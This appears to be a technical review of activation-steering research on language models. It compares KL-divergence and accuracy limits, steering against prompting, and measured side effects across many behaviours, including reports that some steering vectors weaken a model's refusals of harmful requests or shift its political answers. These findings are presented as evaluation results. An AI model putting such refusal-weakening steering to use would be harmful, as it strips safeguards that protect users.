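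Raj also checked whether the gains came from disturbing the model in general. For each setting, Raj tried 20 random directions, adjusting their strengths to cause about the same KL divergence as the real vector on prompts about the other six behaviours. The random directions had an average gain close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors, so the direction of the vector mattered as well as the amount of disruption.

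### Damage outside the three benchmarks

The settings chosen under the 3-point limit on capability loss raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by an average of 6.63% and lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the limit. Neither test was used to choose the strengths.

The mathematics result is imprecise because the test had only 64 questions, and the average loss amounts to six or seven of them. Only 14 of the 56 individual results clearly showed a fall, and the rest were compatible with no change. The averages also include the 15 settings that failed on new questions, so the other settings may have done less harm. Still, stronger steering tended to cause larger losses on both tests, which would be unlikely if the losses were only noise.

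Performance may have dropped more in mathematics than on the three benchmarks because the model has to write out a solution, which gives small errors more chances to add up.

Steering caused other problems in free text. Raj had a language model rate replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, on a scale from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steering was meant to reduce it and 2.77 when it was meant to increase it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both cases. Llama 3.1 also failed to finish its reply within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steering weakened refusal and on 5 of 24 when it strengthened hallucination. The ratings exclude these prompts, so they understate the damage.

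A steering strength that stays within the limit on capability loss may still be worse than a simple instruction in the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that no steering method beat prompting on the trade-off between intended effects and side effects.

### Limiting the KL divergence

A limit on the output distribution needs no benchmark. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, use one to choose a strength for shortening a model's written reasoning. Their vector is the average activation at the end of 50 concise solutions minus the average at the end of 50 wordy ones. They want the KL divergence at each token to be at most ε, which they set to 0.001 nats. Two inequalities turn this into a limit on the strength α:

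KL ≤ ¼ · (length of the change in logits)²

length of the change in logits ≤ α · a + ½ · K · α²

Here a is the rate at which the logits start to move as α increases, and K limits how quickly that rate can change. If K is negligible, the largest safe strength is

α = 2√ε / a

Otherwise, the strength comes from a cubic equation with a further safety reduction.

With ε = 0.001, the difference between two tokens' logits can change by at most 0.09, which agrees with the earlier R²/8 bound. By the margin rule, a change this small can alter which token greedy decoding picks only when two tokens are almost tied, such as 52% against 48%.

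On competition mathematics, the method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average solution from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. Across three models and two tests, solutions became 34% to 67% shorter and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. When Azizi and colleagues raised the strength on the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy began to fall near 0.275, the value their formula had chosen, and was much lower by 0.5.

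However, the formula doesn't guarantee this result, so the measured accuracy is better evidence of safety. Azizi and colleagues estimate a from the median of 50 activations, so the true value is higher than their estimate for about half of them. Their derivation also covers a change to only one token's activation, whereas the method steers every generated token, and attention carries the effects of earlier changes to later tokens. Even if the limit held at every token, the total over a 3,984-token solution could reach 4 nats, which is too much for Pinsker's inequality to rule out a large loss of accuracy.

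*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) avoids some of the approximation by comparing the steered and unsteered predictions while the model runs. It tries a fixed list of strengths and uses the largest one that keeps the divergence between the two predictions below a threshold. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest limiting the loss instead. A developer would first rule out strengths at which the text degenerates, then choose the remaining strength that best expresses the concept without raising the loss too far.

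### Finding a less disruptive direction

A limit on KL divergence allows stronger steering if the vector causes less disruption to begin with. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, calculate the direction that achieves a given change in a concept at the lowest cost. For a small change δ to an activation,

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀGδ

where the matrix G describes how strongly each direction affects the next-token probabilities. It combines the effect of the remaining layers with the Fisher information of the softmax, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in the final vector. If q is the direction in which the concept score rises fastest, the cheapest change that raises the score by ρ is

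δ = ρ · G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose an activation has two numbers, G has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, q is (1, 1) and ρ is 1. Moving straight along q gives δ = (0.5, 0.5) and an output disturbance of 0.625. The formula gives δ = (0.2, 0.8), which raises the concept score by the same amount but reduces the disturbance to 0.4, because more of the change is in the second coordinate, which affects the output less.

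Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They measured the divergence among all tokens except the verbs being changed, so that the intended change didn't count as damage. At the same change in verb form, the median divergence with five other steering methods was 1.4 to 6.5 times as high as with correction for G on GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as high at the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models. Difference-of-means steering still did better in about 30% of cases, and correcting for G gave no significant benefit at the deepest layers tested in the larger models.

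These experiments cover only the next token and don't measure whether answers stay correct. The method also needs several hundred partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for each context, which would be impractical at every token of a long reply. In a small artificial model, the calculated direction stayed close to the best one even when changes were far too large for the KL estimate to be reliable. A developer could therefore use the formula to choose a direction, but should measure the actual KL divergence before relying on a limit.

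### Comparing vectors at equal disruption

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore compares vectors at about the same KL divergence, between 0.09 and 0.11 nats on unrelated prompts. It sets each vector's strength to reach this range, without looking at the effect on behaviour.

On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a steering vector against sycophancy shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits in the intended direction. Random vectors shifted it in the same direction by an average of 1.12 logits, or 26.5% as much. A random vector is as likely as its exact opposite, so effects proportional to the vector should cancel out in the average. The 1.12-logit shift therefore suggests that disruption itself made the model look less sycophantic.

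Luo and colleagues also built control vectors by randomly swapping the two sides of each training pair. This should remove the behaviour from the vector, but a quarter of the controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the original, all with a similarity above 0.8. Raj used the same kind of control, which may explain why the real vectors clearly beat the controls at only 72.5% of settings and random directions of the same length at 96%.

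A further test found harm that had not shown up when divergence was equal. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They scored two models in two ways, and steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong but lowered three when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model contradict users whether or not they were correct. In free text, however, human raters found that steering made the DeepSeek model state the correct fact 17 points more often to users who were wrong, with no loss for users who were right. The Qwen model barely changed.

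### Damage that each limit can miss

An accuracy budget can detect wrong answers that a KL limit allows. In the earlier example of a sum, the last digit became wrong at a divergence of 0.0008 nats. That is within the limit of 0.001 that Azizi and colleagues use, but a benchmark would count the answer as wrong.

A KL limit can catch changes that leave benchmark answers intact. If steering lowers the probability of a right answer from 0.95 to 0.70, greedy decoding still gives that answer and accuracy stays the same. But the KL divergence is at least 0.2 nats, and a user who samples replies would see wrong answers 30% of the time instead of 5%. The settings Raj selected under an accuracy budget raised perplexity by an average that corresponds to about 0.064 nats of extra loss per token. If that is a fair estimate of the KL divergence, the divergence is about 64 times the limit in the reasoning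 experiments.

However, the result of a KL limit depends on the prompts used to measure KL divergence. Unrelated prompts wouldn't have shown that the model tended to contradict users who were right.

A developer could require a strength to pass both kinds of limit and add written mathematics to the protected benchmarks. The mathematics test would need many more than 64 questions. With 64, if steering turned one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, the lower bound on the change in accuracy would already be about −4 points, so almost any strength that changed an answer would fail a 3-point limit. If steering turned 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the test would need at least 427 questions to show that the loss was within 3 points.

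## Unintended effects of steering across many behaviours and methods

A capability budget protects only the abilities it covers, but steering one behaviour usually changes many others. In the broadest comparison, no steering method clearly beat a well-written prompt. However, two other comparisons with prompting used improperly tuned steering strengths, so they probably understate how well steering can perform.

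### Steering and prompting compared

Yang and colleagues tested 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used each method to bring a given concept into the model's answer to an ordinary instruction. A language model scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2. They tried up to 14 strengths for each adjustable method and recorded the side effects at each strength.

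They combined eleven measures of side effects into one score. Two cover the fluency and relevance of the text, two cover social bias, and two cover how the model handles harmful and harmless requests. The other five test knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness and the ability to follow exact instructions. The score is

combined side effect = average over the measures of (change for the worse / range of the measure)

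A 10-point fall in accuracy therefore counts as 0.10, as does a 0.2-point fall in fluency, which is scored from 0 to 2.

At every strength where a steering method expressed the concept more clearly than the prompt, it also had a larger combined side effect. One of the strongest methods was prompt steering replacement (PSR), which learns a strength for each token. When applied at every layer, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

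PSR expressed the concept more clearly than the prompt did, so neither method was better on both measures. The prompt, which another language model wrote separately for each concept, also had only one setting. The comparison therefore doesn't show that prompting is better at every level of control.

A cruder prompt, one fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if the result made no sense, gives some idea of what happens when a prompt is meant to have a stronger effect. The table shows changes on the 9-billion-parameter model for 50 concepts, first with English instructions and then averaged across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instructions. All scores run from 0 to 2, and a negative loss is an improvement.

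| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
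| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 1.32 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The fixed instruction and PSR expressed the concept about equally clearly in English, but the instruction reduced relevance by more than twice as much. Steering can therefore be better than a crude prompt when the developer wants a very strong effect.

Difference-of-means steering increased the concept a third as much as PSR did and reduced relevance nearly twice as much. Learned interventions generally had better trade-offs than averaged directions. This makes sense because training adjusts an intervention according to the text or activations it should produce, whereas averaging includes no test of the direction's effect.

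The choice of layer may have favoured some learned methods. The researchers applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which the developers of three learned methods had already used. Spherical Steering, the rotation method that improved truthfulness in You and colleagues' tests, raised the concept score by only 0.03 here, the same as a control vector made from randomly divided examples. Rotation may be poor at introducing new topics, or layer 20 may be a poor choice for it.

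### New languages and weak settings

The concept usually still appeared when the instructions were in a new language, but relevance and fluency tended to suffer more. On the larger model, 15 methods had enough effect in English to compare. Relevance fell more in the other languages for 14 of them, and fluency fell more for 10. On the smaller model, relevance fell more for 11 of the 13 comparable methods, and fluency fell more for 9. These counts include prompting and fine-tuning.

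HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to generate a vector from a written description, lost nearly twice as much relevance in the other languages. The researchers had chosen each method's strength using English instructions. A developer who tunes steering only in English could therefore underestimate the damage for users who write in other languages.

On the smaller model, steering weakly towards certain concepts raised MMLU accuracy, which it wasn't meant to change. Reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the vector's direction and was not a general effect of small disturbances.

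### The limits of one combined score

Equal weighting can hide serious damage. If a model's accuracy on a four-option knowledge test falls from 60% to 25%, it is doing no better than guessing, but this adds only 0.03 to the combined side effect. Changes can also cancel out. If steering makes a model refuse 20% more of the harmful requests and 20% more of the harmless ones, the combined score stays the same, even though many users would now have harmless requests refused.

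Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights to check whether the result depended on weighting the measures equally. When every set was equally likely, in 99.8% of cases on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one, no other method beat the written prompt on both concept and side effects. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. The result is therefore robust for someone who cares about many abilities, but a developer who cares about only one or two might find a steering method that beats the prompt.

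The test also covers only two fairly small models from the same family. Larger models may follow prompts better, but they may also withstand steering better, so it isn't clear whether prompting or steering would benefit more from a larger model. Comparing the two models also mixes the effect of model size with that of layer depth, because layer 20 is about 77% of the way through the smaller network and 48% of the way through the larger one.

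*Steer Like the LLM*, which introduced PSR, reported more favourable results for steering. The best versions of PSR compared well with prompting on AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark, and on persona traits. The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because AxBench combines only the concept, relevance and fluency scores. On a score of this kind, Yang and colleagues also found PSR ahead of the prompt, by 1.18 to 1.03 on the larger model in English. They found prompting better only when they counted a wider range of side effects.

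*Steer Like the LLM* suggests that filtering out unsuccessful prompted answers before training may help PSR outperform the prompt. But with only 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, PSR's overall gain on the larger model was 0.91, below the prompt's 1.06.

### Did other comparisons choose fair strengths?

*Mind the Performance Gap* reports a much larger difference between steering and prompting. It used Auto Steer, which finds features and sets their strengths automatically from a description of the desired behaviour. The researchers asked two Llama models to answer 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning while showing one of 14 behaviours, such as humour or empathy. Behaviour and coherence scores run from 1 to 5.

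| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request for the behaviour | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, steering | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, prompt and steering | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no request for the behaviour | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, steering | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, prompt and steering | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

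The paper concludes that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. But the prompt barely changed the larger model's behaviour, so it's not surprising that it did no harm. Steering changed the behaviour much more, but was tested at only one strength, which the software's developer recommended. A fair comparison would make the two effects equal by lowering the steering strength or rewriting the prompt to ask for more. The researchers acknowledge that weaker steering might have preserved accuracy.

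On the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the prompt to steering improved all three scores compared with steering alone. The accuracy figures count an answer as wrong if it lacks the required tag, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from poor formatting. The researchers note that missing tags usually went with incoherent text, so formatting alone probably can't explain the drop.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, harmful tendencies, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. They built difference-of-means steering vectors at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the responses from 0 to 100. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, one of which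 was GPT-4.

We can learn little from these averages about steering at a sensible strength. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and coherence approached zero at the high end. They report averages for all trials but not which strengths went into them. If coherence fell linearly from 88 without steering to 14 at a strength of 20, it would average 49 over strengths 1 to 20 but still be above 80 at a strength of 2.

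Bas and Novak also report that steering works better for some behaviours than others. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For imitating famous people, steering scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. They suggest that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge about a person such as Marie Curie. This explanation is plausible, but the category scores fit poorly with their tests of different steering strengths. In those tests, personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier than personas such as pirates, yet the category averages put personality traits well ahead.

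*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) chooses steering strengths more fairly, taking the one that gives the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a capability test. It uses this rule to compare steering durations on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Steering only the start of a response kept most of the control and preserved more capability than steering the whole response. In one example, steering just the last token of the prompt made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then completed the refusal without further steering.

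The 80% rule is still loose, since it allows a model's accuracy to fall from 50% to 40%. The paper also tried only four strengths, each ten times the one before, so the best value could easily lie between two of them.

### Which behaviours change together

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others, using a list of 67 behaviours that includes empathy, giving examples, asking for clarification and refusing risky requests. They built difference-of-means vectors for two Gemma 3 models and a Qwen2.5 model, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 47 or 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour.

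For each vector, the models answered 96 prompts at five strengths, four times each. A language model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to show how a behaviour's score changed with strength. The side effect is the average slope of these lines multiplied by the range of strengths.

The researchers used fairly cautious steering strengths. With a few exceptions, they excluded any that raised perplexity by more than 20% or made the text very repetitive, so the side effects they found mostly occur in text that still reads normally.

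Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. That figure covers the whole range from steering against a behaviour to steering towards it, so going from no steering to the strongest setting would typically change the score by about half as much. Most effects were small, but the largest exceeded one point. In a small control test, random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

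A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the side effects on each model. In this pattern,

effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j ≈ a_i · b_j

where a_i is how much the vector for i makes answers more elaborate, and b_j is how strongly j responds to that. For example, if a vector for minimal answers has an a of −2 and giving examples has a b of 0.4, steering towards minimal answers lowers the score for giving examples by 0.8. More elaborate answers tend to show more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and terse ones show less.

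Changes in answer length alone don't explain the pattern, since steering's effect on length accounted for at most 19% of the variance. Overlapping definitions of the behaviours are also unlikely to explain it, because the strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers accounted for only about 9–10% of the variance in those scores.

However, the pattern mostly describes the largest effects. When the researchers removed it, about half of the significant side effects were largely unchanged. The pattern also described safety behaviours less well on the Gemma models, where it accounted for just over 40% of the combined squared effects on four core ones. A developer who checks only whether answers have become longer or shorter would miss many of these changes.

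### Why similarity between vectors is a poor guide

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between steering vectors, which can be measured before steering to predict side effects, explained at most 19% of the variance in those effects. The best of several adjusted versions explained at most 23%, but they chose the best version for each model after seeing the results, which biases that figure upward.

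One reason is that every similarity measure is symmetric (A is as similar to B as B is to A), but side effects don't have to be. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity measure gives one number for both effects, so it must predict the wrong direction for one of them.

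Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects in opposite directions. A similarity measure predicts the same direction both ways, so at least half of its predictions for these pairs must be wrong. This limits any similarity measure to 87–91% accuracy on direction across all pairs with significant effects both ways, but it can't explain most of cosine similarity's poor performance. The vectors also leave out how later layers respond to them.

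Similarity to a refusal vector was no better as a safety check, because it had no positive correlation with how much steering changed refusals. A vector that looks unrelated to refusal could still affect it. Bas and Novak similarly found that the size of the difference between a vector's positive and negative examples was a poor predictor of whether steering would work, with almost no correlation with the resulting trait score.

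### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

Ong and colleagues predict side effects without steering the model. Their method learns from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses per model, far fewer than the roughly 128,000 steered responses they needed to measure all the effects:

1. For each behaviour j, train a probe r_j that predicts its score from the activations at a later layer.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering would take place, four or five layers earlier.
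3. Apply W to the steering vector v_i, then multiply matching entries of the result and the probe and add them up.

The forecast is

forecast effect of i on j = ⟨W · v_i, r_j⟩

The effects of steering can be asymmetric because each behaviour has one vector for steering and another, its probe, for detection. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probes are (1, −0.4) and (0.3, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then raises uncertainty by 0.3, while steering towards uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.4. The cosine similarity between the steering vectors is zero, so a prediction based on it would miss both effects.

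For the 10% of pairs with the largest forecast effects, the method predicted the direction correctly 68–78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would be right 50–58% of the time. But cosine similarity was right for 66–75% of the pairs in its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The new method's clearest advantages are that it ranks side effects better and works for behaviours with no usable steering vector.

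The forecasting method is much less useful for finding the largest side effects. The top tenth of its forecasts included only 18–23% of the largest measured effects, although it correctly predicted the direction of 90–97% of those. A developer who tested only the behaviours in that top tenth would miss about four in five of the largest effects.

A behaviour's average change when the researchers steered other behaviours predicted the size of side effects better than the forecast did. Of the five behaviours this average ranked highest for each vector, 42–54% were among the most affected, compared with 25–34% for the forecast. But calculating the averages requires steering the same model many times. A developer with this data could use the averages to decide which behaviours to test, and the forecast to estimate which way they will change.

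All these results depend on a language model's scores. Scores from a second model closely matched them, but the evidence from human ratings is weaker. One author rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and these ratings met the paper's standard for agreement on only four behaviours.

### Refusal and other safety behaviour

Steering can also change how a model handles harmful requests, moral questions and pressure from users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to change refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on other kinds of behaviour. Their side-effect score is

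side effect = √(average of the squared changes in score)

With this measure, a gain of 0.1 on one test doesn't cancel a loss of 0.1 on another, as it would in a simple average, but unintended improvements count in the same way as harm.

The average side effect on reasoning tests was below 2 percentage points. Effects on social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and on moral and political judgments exceeded 10 points on the Llama model and were about 5 points on the others. Raj's three benchmarks don't directly measure such changes.

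The effects also differed between models. Steering to reduce one type of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. On Llama, it also weakened refusals of harmful requests and increased bias, even when a gate limited steering to selected prompts.

Siu and colleagues normally chose the steering layer and strength that worked best for the intended behaviour, but excluded settings with an average KL divergence above 0.1 nats on ordinary instructions. Removing this limit made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled the side effects. Replacing the limit with a gate, which turns steering on only for some inputs, generally kept most of the added effectiveness and reduced the side effects. The gate worked poorly for bias because the test questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to set it, and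 it turned steering on too often.
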